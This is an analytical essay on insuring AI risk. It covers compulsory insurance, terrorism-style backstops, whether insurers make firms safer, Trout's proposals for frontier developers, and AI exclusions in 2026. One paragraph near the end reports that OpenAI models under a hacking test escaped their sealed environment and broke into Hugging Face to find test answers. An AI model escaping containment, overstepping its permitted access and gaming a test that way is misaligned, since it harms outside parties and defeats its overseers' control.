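The most intrusive option is to make companies insure their AI activities, as most drivers must insure their cars. Lior thinks this would protect victims and could work for particular uses of AI that are risky and essential, perhaps in medicine or banking. But legislators would first have to settle what existing policies cover, and insurers would have to expand the market quickly. Insurance Europe, the industry's European trade body, opposed the idea in 2024, arguing that compulsory insurance works only in "mature and homogenous markets" and that AI is not one.

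Faure and Li (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and (Compulsory) Insurance*, ask instead whether the activity can cause damage serious enough to bankrupt the company responsible. Liability alone does too little to deter such a judgment-proof company. Compulsory insurance ensures that victims are paid and gives an insurer a reason to check the company's precautions.

This is narrower than requiring insurance for all "high-risk" AI, as the European Parliament had suggested. The proposed AI Act classed software for selecting job applicants as high-risk, but Faure and Li doubt that a claim over such software would bankrupt anyone. Their test also gives different results from Lior's idea of choosing sectors such as banking. A large bank could probably pay for its own AI accidents, while a small robotics start-up might not be able to.

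They also warn that compulsory insurance would turn insurers into "de facto licensors" of AI. If the law required cover and no insurer would sell it, nobody could use the technology. Ben-Shahar and Logue saw an advantage in making insurers gatekeepers, but that assumes insurers know enough to decide who should be allowed to operate. Faure and Li would require insurance only where enough cover is available, and would let companies use alternatives such as their own reserves, bank guarantees or captives. Shipowners already share the cost of oil spills through mutual associations, whose members can monitor one another and may understand the risks better than an outside insurer. These alternatives would suit a company like Amazon, but they would give insurers a smaller role in regulating it.

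#### A government backstop

Lior returned in 2025 to her earlier suggestion of a scheme like the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act. Under the Act, once the Treasury Secretary certifies an attack, the government pays most of an insurer's losses above a deductible of 20% of the insurer's premiums from the previous year.

Suppose an insurer collected $500 million in relevant premiums last year and now faces $400 million in claims. It pays the first $100 million itself. The government reimburses 80% of the remaining $300 million, or $240 million, so the insurer pays $160 million in total.

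Gaschel thought that a cloud outage of 24 to 48 hours could drive insurers out of the market, and a backstop might persuade them to cover such events. Lior thinks a backstop is feasible if both American parties support it. But she expects political resistance, partly because governments have a clearer duty to protect citizens from terrorists than from AI failures. She also doubts that Congress would act before a catastrophe, since it passed the terrorism law only after the attacks of September 11, 2001. She thinks compulsory cover for catastrophic AI risks would need a backstop of this kind, because insurers would otherwise set their policy limits too low for the cover to do much good.

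#### Guidance, funds and limited liability

Lior is most positive about guidance like New York's 2021 framework for cyber insurance, which lists six priorities for insurers, including educating clients and evaluating risks that could affect many of them at once. She calls it a welcome starting point because it sets out what regulators expect of insurers without imposing detailed rules. Such guidance might also help in a soft market if it led all insurers to ask similar questions, though an insurer that wanted more business could still ask fewer.

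In 2017, the European Parliament considered a compensation fund that would pay victims from contributions by AI developers and users. Lior thinks such a fund is premature because it would burden both groups. It would also be hard to decide who should contribute and how much, since nobody has a clear way to categorize the many uses of AI.

Finally, legislators could limit the liability of companies that buy specified insurance and follow agreed safety measures. This would reward companies for buying insurance and give insurers more influence over them. Lior thinks this approach is too uncertain until there is better evidence about which safety measures to require. Faure and Li warn that a cap on liability can leave victims without full compensation and reduce the incentive to prevent harm. They point out that the law can limit how much insurance a company must buy without limiting how much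 it owes.

### How her position has changed

In 2022 Lior thought that AI needed no special insurance policy. Most of her interviewees agreed, at least for the foreseeable future, but she had become less certain. By 2025 she saw AI insurance as a possible "game changer" for small and medium-sized businesses, though she accepted that cyber and technology policies might eventually absorb it. *Unveiling the Quasi-Regulatory Landscape* (Lior, Madhok and Calam, 2025), a summary she wrote with two WTW employees, similarly advises insurers to adapt their existing policies while exploring separate ones.

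Her view of how insurers influence their clients changed more. In 2022 she expected insurers to make safety standards a condition of cover and to respond to new risks faster than courts. In 2025 she still hoped they could fill the gap while governments worked out how to regulate AI. But she also concluded that insurers would see no need for new liability products without new liability rules, so "the law is the first to act." It is difficult to hold both views, because insurers that wait for the law before developing AI policies cannot do much to make up for its absence.

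The interviews give some support to the second view. One underwriting manager said that insurers look at whether a new law lets the government seek fines, lets individuals sue and sets fixed damages. Illinois's biometric privacy law lets individuals sue and sets fixed damages, and it has led to many significant claims. Insurers therefore consider whether a client complies with it before deciding to maintain cover. Here the legislature writes the safety rule, and the insurer gives companies another reason to follow it.

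Her later publications do not settle the matter. In *The Evolving Landscape of AI Insurance*, an article for the American Bar Association, Lior writes that companies are already taking the lead on AI liability instead of waiting for legislators or courts. She cites a Deloitte forecast that AI insurance premiums could reach $4.7 billion a year worldwide by 2032, growing by about 80% a year. That growth rate implies a market of only about $43 million in 2024. Even the 2032 figure is less than a third of the $16.6 billion that Abraham and Sharkey give for cyber insurance in the United States alone.

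WTW published an interview with Lior in February 2026 but recorded it in the summer of 2025, so it does not show how her views developed after that. The accompanying page, *AI liability in practice* (Madhok and Lior, 2026), describes insurers as experimenting with new products and added clauses while much of the market remains unsettled.

Some of her other recent work concerns liability itself. Insurance Business' *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?*, which features Lior, discusses how hard it can be to show that a company should have foreseen what its AI would do, or that a human decision caused the harm. If victims cannot show this, the company may owe nothing, and its liability insurer has less reason to care how it behaves. Her Lawfare piece *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age* is named after a California case about a therapist's duty to protect someone a patient had threatened. According to the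 summary in Drexel University's *Anat Lior, JSD*, it argues that a duty on AI companies to protect or warn users could make their liability clearer. Such a duty would also give insurers a clearer idea of what they were covering.

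## Do insurers make the firms they cover safer, and would they do so for AI?

Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, two insurance law scholars, argued in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022) that most of what insurers do about safety only limits the carelessness that insurance causes. They thought the case for insurers as regulators was too optimistic, including Ben-Shahar and Logue's proposal to give insurers some of the government's work.

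For the hypothetical firm with the $30,000 safeguard, a premium that rose and fell with its risk only brought the firm back to the care it would have taken without insurance. Trout says that Abraham and Schwarcz treat deductibles the same way, as just an uninsured part of the loss. Trout thinks this is misleading because even a small deductible can change behavior by more than its size suggests.

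On this view, insurers regulate only if they reduce harm below the level it would reach without insurance. Competition gives them less reason to try. An insurer that pays to make a client safer may lose that client at the next renewal to a rival that spent nothing on safety and can offer a lower premium. The client may also decide that it now needs less cover. Insurers also often lack the information they need to reduce harm, since they cannot fully observe how careful their clients are.

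The objection is weakest when a firm could not pay for the harm it causes. Such a judgment-proof firm is too careless even without insurance, so an insurer that charges it for the risk can make it more careful. Trout cites research finding that compulsory insurance improved outcomes among drilling companies.

### The record in other kinds of insurance

The effect of insurance on safety varies with what the insurer can observe. In one American study that Trout describes, drivers who agreed to let their insurers monitor them were already safer than average, and became 30% safer once monitoring began. But another study found strong evidence that car insurance in general makes drivers less careful.

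Insurers have a harder time observing what happens in a boardroom. Directors' and officers' insurance pays when shareholders or others sue the people who run a company. In a 2006 study, Tom Baker and Sean Griffith found that these insurers often don't take steps that could meaningfully limit corporate misconduct. In 2015, Shauhin Talesh found that insurers covering employers against employees' discrimination claims mostly coached them on avoiding lawsuits, and did less to promote the healthy workplaces that the law was meant to encourage.

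Cyber insurance is the closest precedent for AI insurance, because it also covers a fast-changing technology with little loss data. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) argue in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* that cyber insurers have largely failed to reduce their clients' overall risk. For years, companies did not have to report most attacks, so insurers could not tell how common or costly they were. In 2019 and 2020, a surge in ransomware, in which hackers lock a company's files and demand payment, took insurers by surprise, and they doubled or tripled many clients' premiums.

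Insurers usually judge a company's security from a long questionnaire. A company may report that it uses multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity at login, but the insurer can't tell from the answer whether the system is set up properly. More accurate checks exist, but many insurers avoid them for fear of upsetting clients. They base most premiums on revenue or industry, so a company that improves its security often gets no discount.

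Insurers also have trouble learning from their own claims. The lawyers they supply to manage a breach sometimes don't want anyone to record which safeguards were in place, because a plaintiff could use that record in court. Keeping no record may reduce what the insurer pays on one claim, but it leaves the insurer without evidence it needs to prevent later ones. Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that in such conditions insurers help clients limit their liability without reducing the risk.

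Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* gives insurers more credit, arguing that their nervousness about cyberattacks in the 2010s helped make multi-factor authentication standard. Schwarcz and Wolff agree that many insurers require it, but say insurers lack good evidence about which safeguards work best. Insurers can therefore spread a common precaution without being able to tell a client what to do next. In *The Dark Side of Insurance* (2023), Avraham and Porat argue that insurers can also make the problem worse, because the ransoms they pay help hackers fund more attacks, which increases demand for insurance.

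Lior replied in 2025 that imperfect guidance is still useful while regulation is missing. That is reasonable for a company that would buy insurance anyway, perhaps because a customer's contract requires it. But it does not answer the critics' main complaint, which is that the guidance comes with cover that weakens the incentive to be careful, and that some of it is about avoiding lawsuits instead of accidents. A government that wants to rely on insurance needs to know whether the guidance improves safety more than the cover reduces it, and Lior's interviews did not measure either effect.

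### Trout's conditions, applied to AI developers

Trout tries to predict when the good effect is larger, using frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems) as the test case. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance but did not fund the research.

Insurance can make firms safer only where they would otherwise take too little care. Trout thinks AI developers are most likely to do so with catastrophes that hurt people who are not their customers. A chatbot that invents facts loses customers, so its developer has a commercial reason to fix it. Preventing a rare disaster brings in few sales, and rivals can copy the safety research, so a developer racing against them may neglect that work. Start-up founders also tend to be overconfident, and the company willing to build the most powerful system fastest may be the one that most underestimates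 the danger.

Trout was surprised to find that judgment-proofness, a firm's inability to pay the damages it owes, mattered less. Commercial insurers could cover at most about $20 billion for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay that themselves, though many of the start-ups could not on their 2025 finances.

Whether insurers would actually correct this carelessness depends on four conditions: the client, the risk, the insurer and the insurance market.

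Insurers put more effort into a few large clients than into many small ones, and industry insiders told Trout that policies above about $100 million get a disproportionate share of attention. Frontier developers are few and large, so insurers would probably give them this attention. They also understand their own technology. But companies of that size can use captives, which are insurers they own themselves, and CSIS reports that Microsoft, Meta and Google have done so for some cyber risks. Trout thinks a captive would do little to restrain the company that owns it.

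The risk itself is much less suitable. A liability insurer can save money by preventing harm or by helping its client avoid blame, and unclear law makes the second option more attractive. Trout therefore prefers clear, strict liability, which Lior also favored for the leverage it gives insurers. Insurers also can't price a danger they haven't thought of. They have priced nuclear accidents fairly well, but the September 11 attacks and the business losses from COVID-19 lockdowns surprised them. Experts have already listed some AI dangers, such as an attack on a power grid, but they may not have thought of others.

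When risks are small, an insurer can sell limited cover at first and use the resulting claims to work out what to charge. Where a single catastrophe could ruin an insurer before it has that experience, insurers usually stay out of the market. Governments had to push them to cover nuclear power and, after 2001, terrorism.

Trout's third condition favors specialists, especially mutuals, which their policyholders own. Even Abraham and Schwarcz accept that specialists can reduce losses. American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers, inspects power plants regularly and bases its premiums partly on what the inspectors find. A few specialist insurers cover AI, but they are new and sell small policies.

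The last condition is a concentrated insurance market, because an insurer with no rivals keeps more of the benefit when it makes its clients safer. American Nuclear Insurers has a monopoly on some of the cover that nuclear plant operators must buy. AI insurers are competing to enter a new market, and may underprice cover to win clients and collect loss data. But a monopoly creates a problem if liability depends on carelessness. Courts often judge a company against normal practice in its industry, so a monopoly insurer that raised the standard for one client would make all its other clients easier to sue. Strict liability avoids this problem because a company is liable whether or not it was careless.

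Trout concludes that insurers will not make frontier AI safer unless governments intervene. Trout would require a few leading developers to insure against named catastrophes for about $2 billion or more each, and would forbid them from using insurers they own. Insurers would not be allowed to exclude the dangers they normally leave out, such as the failure of critical infrastructure. The government would encourage developers to form a mutual insurer, and threaten to make existing insurers provide the cover jointly if the developers did not. Trout thinks a broader rule requiring about $100 million of ordinary cover would achieve little, because insurers would exclude catastrophes and the largest developers would insure themselves.

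Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that an insurer could tell a careful AI company from a careless one. Trout accepts this difficulty but argues that insurers could still require particular safeguards and charge more to companies that operate on a larger scale. Premiums based on scale might lead a developer to release its systems more slowly, but they would not show it which safeguards to adopt, and that guidance was the main attraction of Ben-Shahar and Logue's proposal.

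### An illustration of policy limits

Suppose an AI developer has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $10 billion of harm. The expected harm is $10 million a year. If the developer's insurance policy pays at most $25 million, the insurer's expected payout is only $25,000 a year, so the premium for this risk can reflect only 0.25% of the expected harm.

Suppose a safeguard costs $1 million a year and halves the chance of the disaster. Society would gain $5 million a year in avoided harm. The table shows how much the insurer would save under different coverage limits, including the $300 million OpenAI reportedly has and the $2 billion Trout proposes.

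| Policy limit | Insurer's expected yearly cost | Share of expected harm | Insurer's yearly saving from the safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| $25 million | $25,000 | 0.25% | $12,500 |
| $300 million | $300,000 | 3% | $150,000 |
| $2 billion | $2 million | 20% | $1 million |
| $10 billion | $10 million | 100% | $5 million |

With a $25 million limit, the insurer could not justify a discount of more than $12,500 for a safeguard that costs $1 million. Even with a $2 billion limit, the discount would only just cover the safeguard's cost.

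A low limit also creates little moral hazard, because the developer remains liable for everything above it. A developer that could pay the full $10 billion would still have a reason to buy the safeguard, but one with $1 billion would not, because it would lose everything in the disaster with or without the policy. In that case, the victims would bear most of the harm.

Real premiums include a charge for uncertainty as well as the expected cost. Trout estimates that insurers would want an annual premium of 6% to 10% of the limit for a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover. For a $300 million policy, that is $18 million to $30 million, at least 60 times the expected cost in the illustration. An insurer persuaded by good evidence of safety that the true risk was nearer 1 in 1,000 could lower the premium by millions. A developer might therefore gain more from proving that its systems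 are safe than from making them slightly safer.

### Would a larger market help?

Abraham and Sharkey are more hopeful, and expect AI cover to grow as cyber cover did. They want courts and scholars to consider each kind of AI harm separately, because liability for injuries and property damage need not raise the same problems as other liability. Consistent with this, Schwarcz and Wolff concede that insurers may be able to predict crashes of self-driving cars, which are hard to hide. They are much less confident about chatbots and AI agents, because a victim may never learn that AI played a part in the harm.

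But growth would not by itself make companies safer. Cyber insurance grew into a large business, but Schwarcz and Wolff argue that it still does little to reduce attacks. CSIS accepts this criticism and adds that the market took about 20 years to mature. It recommends shared incident data and independent checks so that AI insurers do not repeat the failure. Fathom, the nonprofit that developed the proposal for these checks, sponsored the CSIS paper.

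More liability would increase demand for cover. In an abstract posted online by the tort scholar Christopher Robinette, Geistfeld explains that many scholars favor strict liability because victims may be unable to prove carelessness when nobody can explain an AI system's decision. But he warns that strict liability would duplicate victims' own health insurance. This problem matters most for common injuries. Trout has argued elsewhere for limiting strict liability to a narrow set of catastrophes. That would duplicate less insurance, but it would not help victims of ordinary AI accidents prove their cases.

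### What insurers were doing in 2026

Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use standard wording that excludes generative AI from general liability policies, which cover businesses when they injure people or damage property. CSIS reports that more than 60 insurance groups have applied to use AI exclusions, and that state regulators have approved over 80% of such requests. Insurers may choose not to use an approved exclusion. AIG, for example, said it had no current plans to do so.

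Some insurers have begun excluding generative AI from their policies. Rosanes (2026), in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, reported 2,369 records of generative AI exclusions in force by August. A month later, Rosanes (2026), in *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*, warned that businesses using generative AI anywhere in their work might have gaps in coverage that their brokers had not noticed. In October, Recamara (2026), in *AI exclusions are spreading through commercial policies*, reported that brokers were urging clients to check their policies. A few thousand exclusions is a small number for a country with millions of businesses, so silent AI probably remains common.

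AI exclusions can be very broad. The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed to exclude any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a company could lose its cover just because a plaintiff mentioned AI in a lawsuit. John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned that broad exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

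Exclusions can make a company more careful, because it has to pay for the excluded accidents itself. But the company does not learn from them which precautions work, and they do little to deter a company that cannot pay.

Lior predicted in 2023 that insurers would exclude AI and then sell specialized cover to fill the gap. The second step has begun on a small scale. The insurer CFC added explicit AI cover to seven of its products in June 2026. Armilla offers limits of up to $25 million, and AIUC up to $50 million. AXA XL covers companies that develop or deploy their own generative models, but not those that use services such as ChatGPT.

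Frontier developers have much less cover than they may need. OpenAI reportedly has $300 million of cover, a fifth of the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay from its own funds to settle a copyright case. Developers also pass risk to their business customers. OpenAI's standard terms limit its liability, except for intellectual property claims, to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. This leaves much of the risk, and the need for insurance, with companies that cannot change the model.

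In 2022, Lior expected insurers to make safety standards a condition of cover, and AIUC is the closest example. Its clients must meet a standard for AI agents called AIUC-1, and outside evaluators test them every quarter. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice software, became a named policyholder in February 2026. This is evidence that a company will accept regular testing in return for insurance. To show that the standard reduces harm, researchers would have to compare certified companies with similar uncertified ones. The evidence on Hartford's boilers lacks the same kind of comparison.

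In July 2026, OpenAI had the kind of accident that Trout thinks insurers could help prevent. It was testing its models' hacking skills in a sealed environment, with their safeguards switched off. The models escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a company that had no contract with OpenAI, because they expected to find the test answers there. An insurer that covered such accidents would have had a reason to inspect the environment before the test. But the industry was already moving away from such coverage. Eleven days before OpenAI acknowledged its role, the organization that writes standard American policy wording confirmed that it was drafting exclusions for AI agents.

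Illinois and New York have filled part of the gap that Lior described by requiring outside audits of frontier developers. But neither state licenses the auditors or sets standards for their independence, and CSIS warns that developers may simply choose their own reviewers and file the paperwork.
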